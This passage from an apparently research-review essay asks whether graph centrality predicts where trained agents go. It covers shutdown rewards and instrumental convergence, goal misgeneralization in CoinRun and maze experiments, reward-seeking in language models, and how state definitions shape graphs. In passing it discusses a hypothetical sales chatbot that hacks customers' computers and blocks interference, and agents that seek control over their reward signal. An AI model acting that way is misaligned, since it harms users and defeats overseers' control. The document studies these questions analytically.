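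Assuming that shutdown gives its reward only once has a large effect. In the theory of optimal policies, a terminal state gives its reward at every later step. Shutdown would then be one of six states where the agent could stay, and a far-sighted agent with independent random rewards would choose it 1/6 of the time. If shutdown gives its reward only once, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal for fewer than one reward function in 200,000 at γ = 0.9. The prediction therefore depends on whether the agent's goal treats being switched off as a single event or as a lasting condition, which we can't determine from the graph.

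Krakovna and Kramar assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it knows from training. If rewards can be negative, shutting down may be the best way to avoid further losses.

Step 4 also seems to require that the agent could not have gone from its training states to the new ones. Otherwise, a high reward in a new state might make leaving worthwhile, and the swapped goal would no longer explain why the agent stayed. The assumption about returning only rules out going from the new states to the training states.

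Suppose a wall separates states 3 and 4 on the line during training, and the agent learns to go to state 3 and stay there. We then remove the wall, which connects the familiar states to new ones. If the agent is long-sighted and each state has an independent random reward, we know only that state 3 has a higher reward than states 1 and 2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
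| Random goals, no training | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Random goals that fit the training | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The best of three states has a 3 in 5 chance of also being the best of five, so most of these agents stay where they are. But this assumes that the agent values a location the same way with and without the wall. If its goal can treat "state 3 without the wall" as a new situation, training no longer constrains it, and each state again has a 20% chance of being the best. Krakovna and Kramar make this more permissive assumption in their example, a video game called CoinRun, where they count every state with the coin in an unfamiliar place as new.

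### Agents that went where the reward used to be

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found the same behaviour.

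A count of how often the agent gets the coin can hide this failure. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent that trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it.

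The count is high because an agent can pass through a state without aiming to stay there. On the line of five states, an agent that starts in state 1 and has learned to go to the right end always crosses states 2, 3 and 4, so it touches a coin in any of them without aiming for it. Only its behaviour after touching the coin, or in a level where the coin is off its route, reveals its goal.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were more likely to pursue the coin when its position was random in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to pursue coins anywhere.

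*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variety agents need in their training levels, using three grid environments with a mouse. In most training levels, the intended goal and a simpler substitute called for the same behavior. The experimenters varied the proportion of levels where the two goals diverged from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on levels where they diverged.

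| Environment | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Proportion of levels needed for standard training to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys, even more than the chests require | About 10% |

These numbers probably don't carry over to other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that, in a modified CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure with 2% of levels.

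Levels in which the goals diverge can be too rare to correct the agent. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the goals diverge in 1% of levels, an agent that fails in all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score may therefore leave the agent with the substitute goal. This calculation proves only that the failure is possible, but the experiments show that it happens.

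Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy based on *regret*, the difference between the best score possible in a level and the score the agent gets. During training, an adversary repeatedly selects levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary gives it more of those levels. They prove that in an idealized version of this training, where the adversary can select any level, the agent comes close to the best possible score under the true goal on any mixture of levels.

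In practice, all the regret-based methods worked in Cheese in the Corner when only 1% of levels showed the difference. But the adversary has to know the highest possible score in a level. In Keys and Chests, a method that estimated this from the agent's best result so far in the level did worse than standard training. High scores are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the regret.

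In both CoinRun and Cheese in the Corner, the agents went to the edge of the environment because the designers had put the reward there during training and the agents had learned to go to that location, not because they prefer edges in general. An end of the line has the lowest score on all four centrality measures, yet an agent that has learned to go there will do so every time.

### Training history as a predictor

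Since trained agents return to what used to bring reward, their training history may predict their destinations better than the graph does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in mazes of 8 × 8 cells. Each maze in the main training runs contained a single object, such as a red cross. The agent received 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 on every other step. (The step cost already breaks Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that no reward is negative.)

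The 12 possible training objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents each trained with only one object, and the other 96 trained with one and then another, for 3 million steps per object. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes absent from training, and ran 100 episodes per pair.

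The agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Instead, a single score per object described them well:

P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This is good evidence that trained agents can have consistent preferences in new situations, though it doesn't show that they represent a goal internally.

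Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, which fits earlier findings about image-processing networks, and crosses had the strongest influence. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the second object lacked the preferred feature. If both objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. In those cases, reversing the order of the stages could substantially change the final preferences.

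The paper also presents a model that predicts an agent's choices from the sequence of objects it was trained on. The model represents the agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training would adjust those numbers to earn more reward. It fitted the choices well and worked on kinds of training sequence it had not seen. Its input includes the objects and the order in which the agent met them, but not the centrality of their locations.

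### Explorers trained on curiosity

The graph can matter more when the reward itself comes from the graph. Patankar, Ouellet and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsically Motivated Graph Exploration Using Network Theories of Human Curiosity*, trained agents to explore graphs of 50 nodes, visiting 10 different nodes per episode. The reward depended only on the links among the nodes the agent had visited so far. They used two such rewards, each based on a theory of human curiosity:

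- The *gap* reward is the number of independent loops in the visited part of the graph that triangles do not fill in. It reflects the theory that curious people look for gaps in their knowledge.
- The *compression* reward measures how much more briefly one can describe a random walk on the visited part by grouping its nodes into clusters. It reflects the theory that people want knowledge they can summarize.

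The agents used a neural network that estimated the long-term value of each possible next node. Its only inputs were the node's degree and statistics about the degrees of its neighbours. For each of four types of graph, Patankar and colleagues trained agents on 100 graphs and tested them on 10 others. The four types were random geometric graphs, which link nodes that are close in space; Watts–Strogatz graphs, which are rings with some links redirected; Barabási–Albert graphs, which grow by attaching new nodes mainly to well-connected ones; and Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link.

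They compared the trained agents with four simple rules: choose a random node, the node with the highest degree, the node with the lowest degree, or the node that brings the most reward immediately. The average total rewards were:

| Reward and graph | Random | Highest degree | Lowest degree | Best next reward | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, random geometric | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
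| Gap, Watts–Strogatz | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.59 | 2.71 | 3.30 |
| Gap, Barabási–Albert | 7.59 | 2.57 | 3.93 | 19.33 | 21.97 |
| Gap, Erdős–Rényi | 9.20 | 9.64 | 4.95 | 25.20 | 24.06 |
| Compression, random geometric | 8.61 | 8.93 | 7.86 | 9.62 | 9.27 |
| Compression, Watts–Strogatz | 7.12 | 6.79 | 6.94 | 7.67 | 7.17 |
| Compression, Barabási–Albert | 6.93 | 8.53 | 5.90 | 8.67 | 8.56 |
| Compression, Erdős–Rényi | 6.77 | 6.93 | 6.02 | 8.26 | 7.88 |

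For the gap reward, going to the highest-degree node was often worse than choosing at random. High-degree nodes in a random geometric graph lie in dense neighbourhoods, where triangles fill in almost every loop. Dense neighbourhoods help with the compression reward, and on Barabási–Albert graphs the highest-degree rule did almost as well as the trained agent.

These totals measure reward rather than visits, but the agents trained on gaps cannot simply have moved to the neighbour with the most links, because they would have earned far less. The agents trained on compression may have done something similar to that on Barabási–Albert graphs, although different routes can earn the same reward. So whether degree predicts well where these agents go depends on the reward they were trained on, even though both rewards are computed entirely from the graph.

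Patankar and colleagues then used the trained agents to build a new centrality measure. Ordinary PageRank follows a walker that usually chooses a link at random and sometimes jumps elsewhere. In their version, the walker prefers next nodes that a trained agent rates highly, and it jumps back to nodes a particular person recently visited. They combined the resulting scores with ordinary PageRank and tested how highly each measure ranked the node the person chose next.

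The data came from people choosing films on MovieLens, books on Amazon and articles in Wikispeedia. The improvements over ordinary PageRank were:

| Data | Gap agent | Compression agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 4.2% ± 2.1% | 5.1% ± 1.5% | 7.9% ± 1.7% |
| Amazon Books | 5.4% ± 1.9% | 4.6% ± 1.6% | 9.6% ± 1.9% |
| Wikispeedia | 2.9% ± 2.9% | 12.2% ± 3.2% | 32.2% ± 7.7% |

Using both agents helped most in all three cases. Part of the advantage may come from the combined measure's flexibility, because it includes ordinary PageRank as a special case and adds weights that Patankar and colleagues fitted to human choices. They tested it on separate choices, which guards against overfitting. Even so, the improvement may not come from curiosity, because a walker that remembers its path might predict people better for other reasons.

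Patankar and colleagues also derived their centrality measure from the preferences of agents they had already trained, then used it to predict people. The measure therefore cannot predict where unfamiliar agents will go before someone has trained them.

None of these experiments compares how often trained agents visit each state with the state's centrality across many goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came fairly close when they tested an agent in one maze with the cheese in 122 different places, keeping the walls and starting position fixed, but they recorded the reward for each place and not the cells the agent crossed. A direct test would train many agents with different rewards on the same graph and count passing through a state separately from staying in it. Comparing these agents with optimal agents that have the same rewards would show how much of any mismatch with centrality comes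 from training.

### When training resembles a random draw

The experiments suggest that training does not pick uniformly among the goals that fit it. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the original training equally well. If training picked uniformly between them, agents would seek the coin about half the time, but they typically headed for the end. Brown and Young's agents also preferred some features to others in ways that one could predict from their training history.

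Randomly drawn destinations are a more plausible assumption for a population of agents than for a single agent. If designers train many agents on the same graph and reward each for reaching a different state, the agents' destinations may be spread widely even though each agent's goal is predictable. Betweenness could then help predict which states the population passes through, provided the agents have learned short routes.

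Variety within one agent's training can have a similar effect. An agent that trains on the line with a coin always in state 5 may learn to go to the right end, while one that trains with coins in every state is more likely to learn to go to the coin. If coins later appear at random, the second agent's trips resemble those of a courier with random destinations, and betweenness again helps predict where it goes.

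But varied training may also favour a more general strategy than its designers intended. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simplified mathematical model, compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to dominate, even if it is very rare at first.

A crude calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a general strategy starts out 1,000 times weaker than a specialized skill, and each successful episode makes any strategy that works in it 1.1 times stronger. After 100 episodes in one environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the skill is still 1,000 times stronger. If the 100 episodes are spread evenly over ten environments that each need a different skill, each skill grows in only ten episodes, while the general strategy grows in all 100. The general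 strategy is then about five times stronger than any of the skills.

The calculation assumes that the general strategy works well enough everywhere to compete with specialized skills. It may not do so if seeking reward takes extra reasoning or the agent misjudges what will bring reward. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits of a model more common during reinforcement learning. They propose it as a shared basis for testing the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about such changes.

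Unlike agents with independent random goals, reward-seeking agents might all go to the same state if it gave control over the reward signal, however peripheral it was and whatever tasks they had trained on. Evidence on whether training makes language models seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that further training made a model side more with its grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3.

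## Language-model agents: how the choice of states changes the graph

A language model that answers a shop's customers has no obvious list of states, unlike an agent in a maze. Someone has to decide which situations count as the same state. They could treat every conversation as a separate state, or record only what the customer has bought so far. This choice determines the graph's nodes and arrows, and therefore every centrality score and the number of places to stay.

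### Conversations as a tree

If the state is the whole conversation so far, no state can occur twice, because every message makes the conversation longer. If we ignore the customer's messages and assume the agent always has ten possible replies, there are 10 possible states after one reply and 100,000 after five, and exactly one route leads to each. The graph is a tree with ten branches at every state.

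If the conversation never ends, the possible futures have the same structure from every state, so all states have equal POWER under independent random rewards. Every reply is also equally likely to be optimal, because swapping the rewards of two branches swaps which one is better. If all conversations instead end after the same number of replies, any two states of equal length have the same degree, closeness and betweenness centrality, whether the last reply was helpful or insulting.

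A critic of Turner's theory raised this problem in an online discussion with the example of a sales chatbot. The critic thought that a sufficiently capable chatbot rewarded for customers' payments might write text that hacks a customer's computer, and then stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this describes one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. In the conversation tree, events in the world don't change which messages the agent can choose, so most reward functions over conversations give it no reason to seek control.

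### An action log on the line

The critic also argued that any environment becomes such a tree if you add a log of the agent's past actions to the state. The log doesn't affect what the agent can do, so it seems odd that it should affect our predictions.

On the line of five states, suppose again that every state has the same three actions (left, stay and right), even at the walls. If the agent starts in the middle, there are nine possible logs after two actions. One ends in state 1, two in state 2, three in state 3, two in state 4 and one in state 5. Each of these nine logged states leads to three new ones, one for each action.

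When γ is near 0, the log raises the POWER of the end states from 0.667 to 0.75, the same as everywhere else, because the agent always has three new states to choose from. As γ approaches 1, POWER rises to about 0.88 everywhere. This is higher than the 0.83 on the ordinary line because the agent never runs out of new rewards.

The log also changes what optimal agents do. If every *logged state*, rather than every position, has its own independent reward, all sequences of actions are equally likely to be optimal. An observer who doesn't know the rewards would then see the optimal agent move exactly like a random walker.

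This matters most when the agent can get stuck. If there is no way back from state 5, a long-sighted agent that starts elsewhere goes there for one reward function in five, as long as rewards depend only on position. If rewards depend instead on the log, and the log keeps recording the actions the agent attempts after it is stuck, the agent wanders like a random walker. It will eventually end up in state 5, so it no longer tends to avoid dead ends.

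Turner agreed with the mathematics but not with the conclusion. If we carry the original rewards over to the larger graph, all logged states with the same position have the same reward, so the rewards are no longer independent and every original prediction still holds. Independent rewards for logged states describe an agent that cares about its exact sequence of past actions, and such goals can favour any behaviour. Turner also objected that an ordinary log would not keep recording an agent's choices after the agent had been destroyed.

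The critic replied that the log need not be artificial. A security camera's recording may be part of the state, and in some physical systems one can reconstruct the whole past from the present. The critic suggested giving more weight to goals with short descriptions, since most goals that depend on a long history need long descriptions. Turner accepted that one could calculate POWER with such weights, but he doubted they would have the desired effect, because many goals about past actions are also simple.

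### Who chooses the states

Turner holds that the person making the prediction cannot choose the states freely. The agent's interface (the inputs it receives and the actions it can take) and the way the environment responds together determine the MDP. For example, one can check how the Pac-Man program encodes the game and see that being eaten is not 5 googolplex different states. If it were, most reward functions would favour dying at once.

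Another critic replied that this only moves the choice of states to the agent's designer. A Pac-Man agent could have three states: the start, being eaten, and surviving. If the rewards were independent and random, a long-sighted agent would then choose to be eaten half the time. The critic thought an agent with such a crude model would play too badly to be useful, and an extremely detailed model would be too cumbersome, so reasonable models would probably give similar predictions. Turner, who never claimed that only one interface is possible, would combine beliefs about which interface an agent will have with beliefs about its rewards given that interface.

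For a language model, Turner's rule gives the tree again, because the model's input is the conversation. The tree isn't very helpful, since independent random rewards on it favour no reply over any other. A more informative graph has to merge conversations that are equivalent under the agent's goals, so building one requires knowing something about those goals.

### Splitting one state into three

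Recording an irrelevant detail can also create a tendency. Suppose again that the agent can't leave state 5, and that it can enter it by pressing a red, green or blue button. If we record the button's colour, state 5 becomes three terminal states, each with an arrow from state 4.

| | One state 5 | Three versions of state 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reward functions for which a long-sighted agent from elsewhere settles there | 20% | 43% |
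| Betweenness of states 2, 3 and 4 | 5, 6 and 3 | 7, 10 and 9 |
| Outgoing harmonic closeness of states 3 and 4 | 3 and 2.83 | 4 and 4.83 |

The share rises because three of the seven places to stay are now versions of state 5. State 4 also overtakes state 2 in betweenness and state 3 in harmonic closeness, even though the walls and doors are unchanged.

Whether these new scores are right depends on the agent's goals. If each colour has its own independent reward, a long-sighted agent that starts in one of the first four states passes through state 4 on 9 of 28 equally likely trips, instead of 3 of 20, and betweenness predicts this correctly. If the agent doesn't care about the colour, the three versions count as one, as in the Dreamland example, and the old figures are correct.

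Whether the agent controls the detail also matters. If a lamp turns red, green or blue at random as the agent enters, the agent's expected reward is the average of the three colors' rewards. This average is less likely than a single random reward to beat the best of the other four states, so the share *falls* from 20% to about 11%.

An action log that stops when the agent enters state 5 is an extreme case of splitting. Every route to state 5 then leads to a different terminal state, and the number of routes is unlimited. As γ approaches 1, the agent can nearly always find a version of state 5 with a reward close to 1, which is better than the 0.88 per step it could get by moving around forever. Agents therefore end up in the same dead end for 20%, 43% or nearly all reward functions, depending on what we record about their route.

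### A graph of words

One can also build a graph by recording which states an agent moves between, instead of deriving it from the environment's rules. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a word game. A language model was given a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26, such as WIZARDS, and asked for another such word, such as BUZZY. The model saw only the current word and the instructions, so each word was a complete state. The words it produced then became new prompts, for a total of about 20,000 attempts per model.

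GPT-5 Nano produced a graph of 645 words and 9,473 different transitions. Of these words, 630 (97.7%) formed a single strongly connected component, in which every word can lead to every other. Within this component, the long-run share of visits to each word doesn't depend on the starting word. The other 15 words appeared as answers, but Song and colleagues never used them as prompts, so the sampled graph has no transitions out of them. Taken literally, they would be dead ends where every walk eventually stopped. Song and colleagues sensibly set them aside, since those transitions are missing only because they weren't tested.

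The main finding concerns the direction of movement between words. Song and colleagues tested for *detailed balance*, which means that in the long run the agent goes from any word f to any other word g as often as it goes back:

π(f) · P(g | f) = π(g) · P(f | g).

Here π(f) is the long-run share of visits to f, and P(g | f) is the probability of answering g when prompted with f. The random walkers on the line have this property, but an agent that tends to go around a loop in one direction does not.

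If detailed balance holds, each word has a potential V and is visited in proportion to exp(−V). The difference in potential between two words is then the logarithm of the ratio of the transition probabilities in the two directions. Song and colleagues fitted potentials to the measured transitions and compared the differences with these logarithms. They also simulated a lower reference for the correlation between the two by redrawing the destinations at random, and an upper one by generating transitions that obeyed detailed balance.

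| Agent | States | Random destinations | Measured correlation | Detailed balance imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, word game | 645 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Several models, fitting formulas to data | 7,484 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 Nano, meaningless strings of numbers | 64 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

Detailed balance is therefore a fair approximation for the two meaningful tasks and a poor one for the strings of numbers. If it held exactly and we weighted each link by the flow π(f) · P(g | f), the visits to a word would be proportional to its weighted degree, the sum of the weights on its links. But the weights are calculated from the visits, so this doesn't let us predict visits from the graph alone.

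Song and colleagues also calculated long-run visits with a version of PageRank that used the measured transition probabilities. After they grouped the words into bins and averaged each bin, the resulting potentials had a correlation of 0.97 with the fitted ones. This agreement suggests the calculations are sound, but both methods used the same transitions, and Song and colleagues note that PageRank cannot independently test detailed balance. It also doesn't test whether centrality predicts visits. That test would require a centrality score calculated without using how often the model chose each word.

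Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in the same game show how much the definition of a step can matter. The model produced only five valid words and nearly always went to ATTITUDE. When prompted with ATTITUDE, it gave a different valid word in 62 of 3,542 attempts and otherwise repeated ATTITUDE or gave an invalid word. From each of the three words it reached this way, it always went straight back to ATTITUDE.

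If we count a failed attempt as staying in place, the model spends about 98% of its time at ATTITUDE. If we discard failed attempts, it alternates between ATTITUDE and another word, so it spends exactly 50% of its time there. The arrows between different words are the same in both cases.

### RewardFlow

Researchers who train language-model agents also build graphs from recorded behaviour, but they use these graphs to improve the agents. An agent that shops online or tidies a simulated house often learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. It may have taken many useful steps before a single mistake, and the final result doesn't show which steps were useful.

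*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining several attempts at the same task. It merges states that occur in more than one attempt and marks the states where an attempt succeeded. Each state with a recorded path to success gets a value of γᵈ, where d is the number of steps in the shortest such path and γ is 0.9. All other states get 0. The reward for an action is the change in value it causes.

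Suppose the task is to reach state 5 on the line. One attempt goes from state 3 to state 4, turns back and runs out of time. Another goes from 3 to 4 to 5. In the merged graph, state 4 is one step from success and has a value of 0.9, while state 3 has a value of 0.81. The failed attempt therefore gets a reward of 0.09 for moving to state 4 and −0.09 for turning back. RewardFlow adds this signal to the usual one for the outcome of the whole attempt.

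The method depends on merging the right states, and Feng and colleagues use different rules for each environment:

- In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a state includes the current description, what the agent is carrying, and changes such as whether it has washed an apple.
- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it is the current page together with the product options the agent has selected.
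- In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it is the exact layout of the board.
- In search tasks, retrieved texts count as the same state if a language model's numerical representations of them are similar enough.

Merging different situations into one state can add routes to the graph that are impossible in the environment. In ALFWorld, an agent that has just washed an apple may see the same description as before, that it is carrying an apple. If the two situations became one state, the graph would contain a path to success that skips the washing. Failed commands cause a similar problem because ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for all of them. Treating this message as a state would connect unrelated rooms and tasks. Before training, 41% of one model's actions were invalid, so the error message might well have been the most central state in its graph.

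Feng and colleagues compared RewardFlow with several other training methods, including GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state but scores each one only by what followed in its own attempt. Success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters were:

| Environment | GiGPO, 3B | RewardFlow, 3B | GiGPO, 7B | RewardFlow, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.6% | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.6% |
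| WebShop | 62.0% | 62.7% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Sokoban | 19.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 67.4% |

RewardFlow's large advantage in Sokoban seems to come mainly from faster learning. When trained for twice as many steps and in larger batches, the 3B agents reached 78.4% with GiGPO and 81.8% with RewardFlow.

The definition of a state strongly affected the results in ALFWorld. The 3B agent's success rate fell from 75.5% to 53.9% without RewardFlow's rules for distinguishing states, and to 60.2% without its removal of invalid actions. In a longer training run, GiGPO's success rate rose from 75.2% to 78.6% when it used the same rules and also removed invalid actions, while RewardFlow reached 82.8%. So nearly half of RewardFlow's advantage over GiGPO in that comparison came from these two steps rather than from the graph.

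In the search tasks, the choice of states hardly affected accuracy. Feng and colleagues varied the similarity required for merging from 0.80 to 1.00, and accuracy stayed between 43.8% and 45.0%. Each graph had at most 20 transitions, so there may have been little to merge.

Sensible definitions of a state can still produce different rewards. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write a program for merging ALFWorld states without showing it their own rules. The program's rewards matched theirs exactly for 95% of actions, but most actions earned no reward under either definition. Among actions that earned a reward under at least one definition, 78% matched.

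RewardFlow's values measure only the distance to success in one task, so they are not a general centrality score like closeness. Feng and colleagues also tried a version of PageRank that spreads value from successful states by a random walk. It did worse than shortest paths. A 1.5B agent's success rate in ALFWorld was 52.3% with PageRank and 62.8% with shortest paths, and a 3B agent's success rate in Sokoban was 35.2% and 49.5%, respectively.

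A related method does use centrality. In *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*, Yuan, Gong and colleagues (2025) scored each state by multiplying its betweenness in a graph of recorded attempts by its text's similarity to the task description. Training then gave more weight to actions that led to high-scoring states. Their 7B agent succeeded in 96.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.5% of WebShop tasks. With betweenness alone, these rates fell to 89.5% and 73.2%, about the same as the paper reports for GiGPO. Yuan and colleagues explain that some central states, such as general product lists, may have little to do with the task.

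### Predicting visits from visits

These graphs are useful for training, but they can't independently predict where the agents go, because a state appears in them only if an agent has visited it. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), which merges identical states in a similar way, describes its graph as representing dynamics "induced by interactions of the policy".

Suppose we record an agent that always walks from state 3 to state 5 on the line. The recorded graph contains only states 3, 4 and 5, and only state 4 has a betweenness above 0. Betweenness therefore identifies the state that the agent passes through, but only because we have already watched it do so. The full line also includes states 1 and 2, where the agent could have gone, and state 3 has the highest betweenness there.

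The recorded graph also changes with the amount of data and the agent's skill. In Yuan and colleagues' WebShop experiment, the average graph grew from 36 states with 4 attempts per task to 172 with 24 attempts, although the shop was the same. In ALFWorld, the graphs from a 1.5B agent trained with RewardFlow averaged 24 states before training, 33 after 50 training steps and 20 after 100. By then the agent rarely took an invalid action and succeeded more often, so it probably took fewer detours. A change in centrality between two such graphs may therefore reflect a change in the agent, even if the environment is the same.

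A fair test would define the states before anyone looked at which ones the agents visited. The graph should come from the environment's rules or from separate exploration, so that it includes moves the tested agents never make. As with other trained agents, one could then count separately how often the agents pass through each state and how often they stay there, for many goals. Centrality would be informative if it predicted these counts better than a random walk on the same graph, and still did so under other reasonable definitions of a state.

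Sokoban would be a good place to start. Its rules determine every legal move, and the exact board layout is a natural state. Feng and colleagues used boards of only 6 × 6 squares, small enough to list every position reachable from the start of a puzzle. Pushing a box into a corner is irreversible, so Sokoban would also test how well each measure handles one-way moves. The agents would need varied goals, such as different target squares for the boxes, because agents with the same goal might follow similar routes regardless of the states' centrality.
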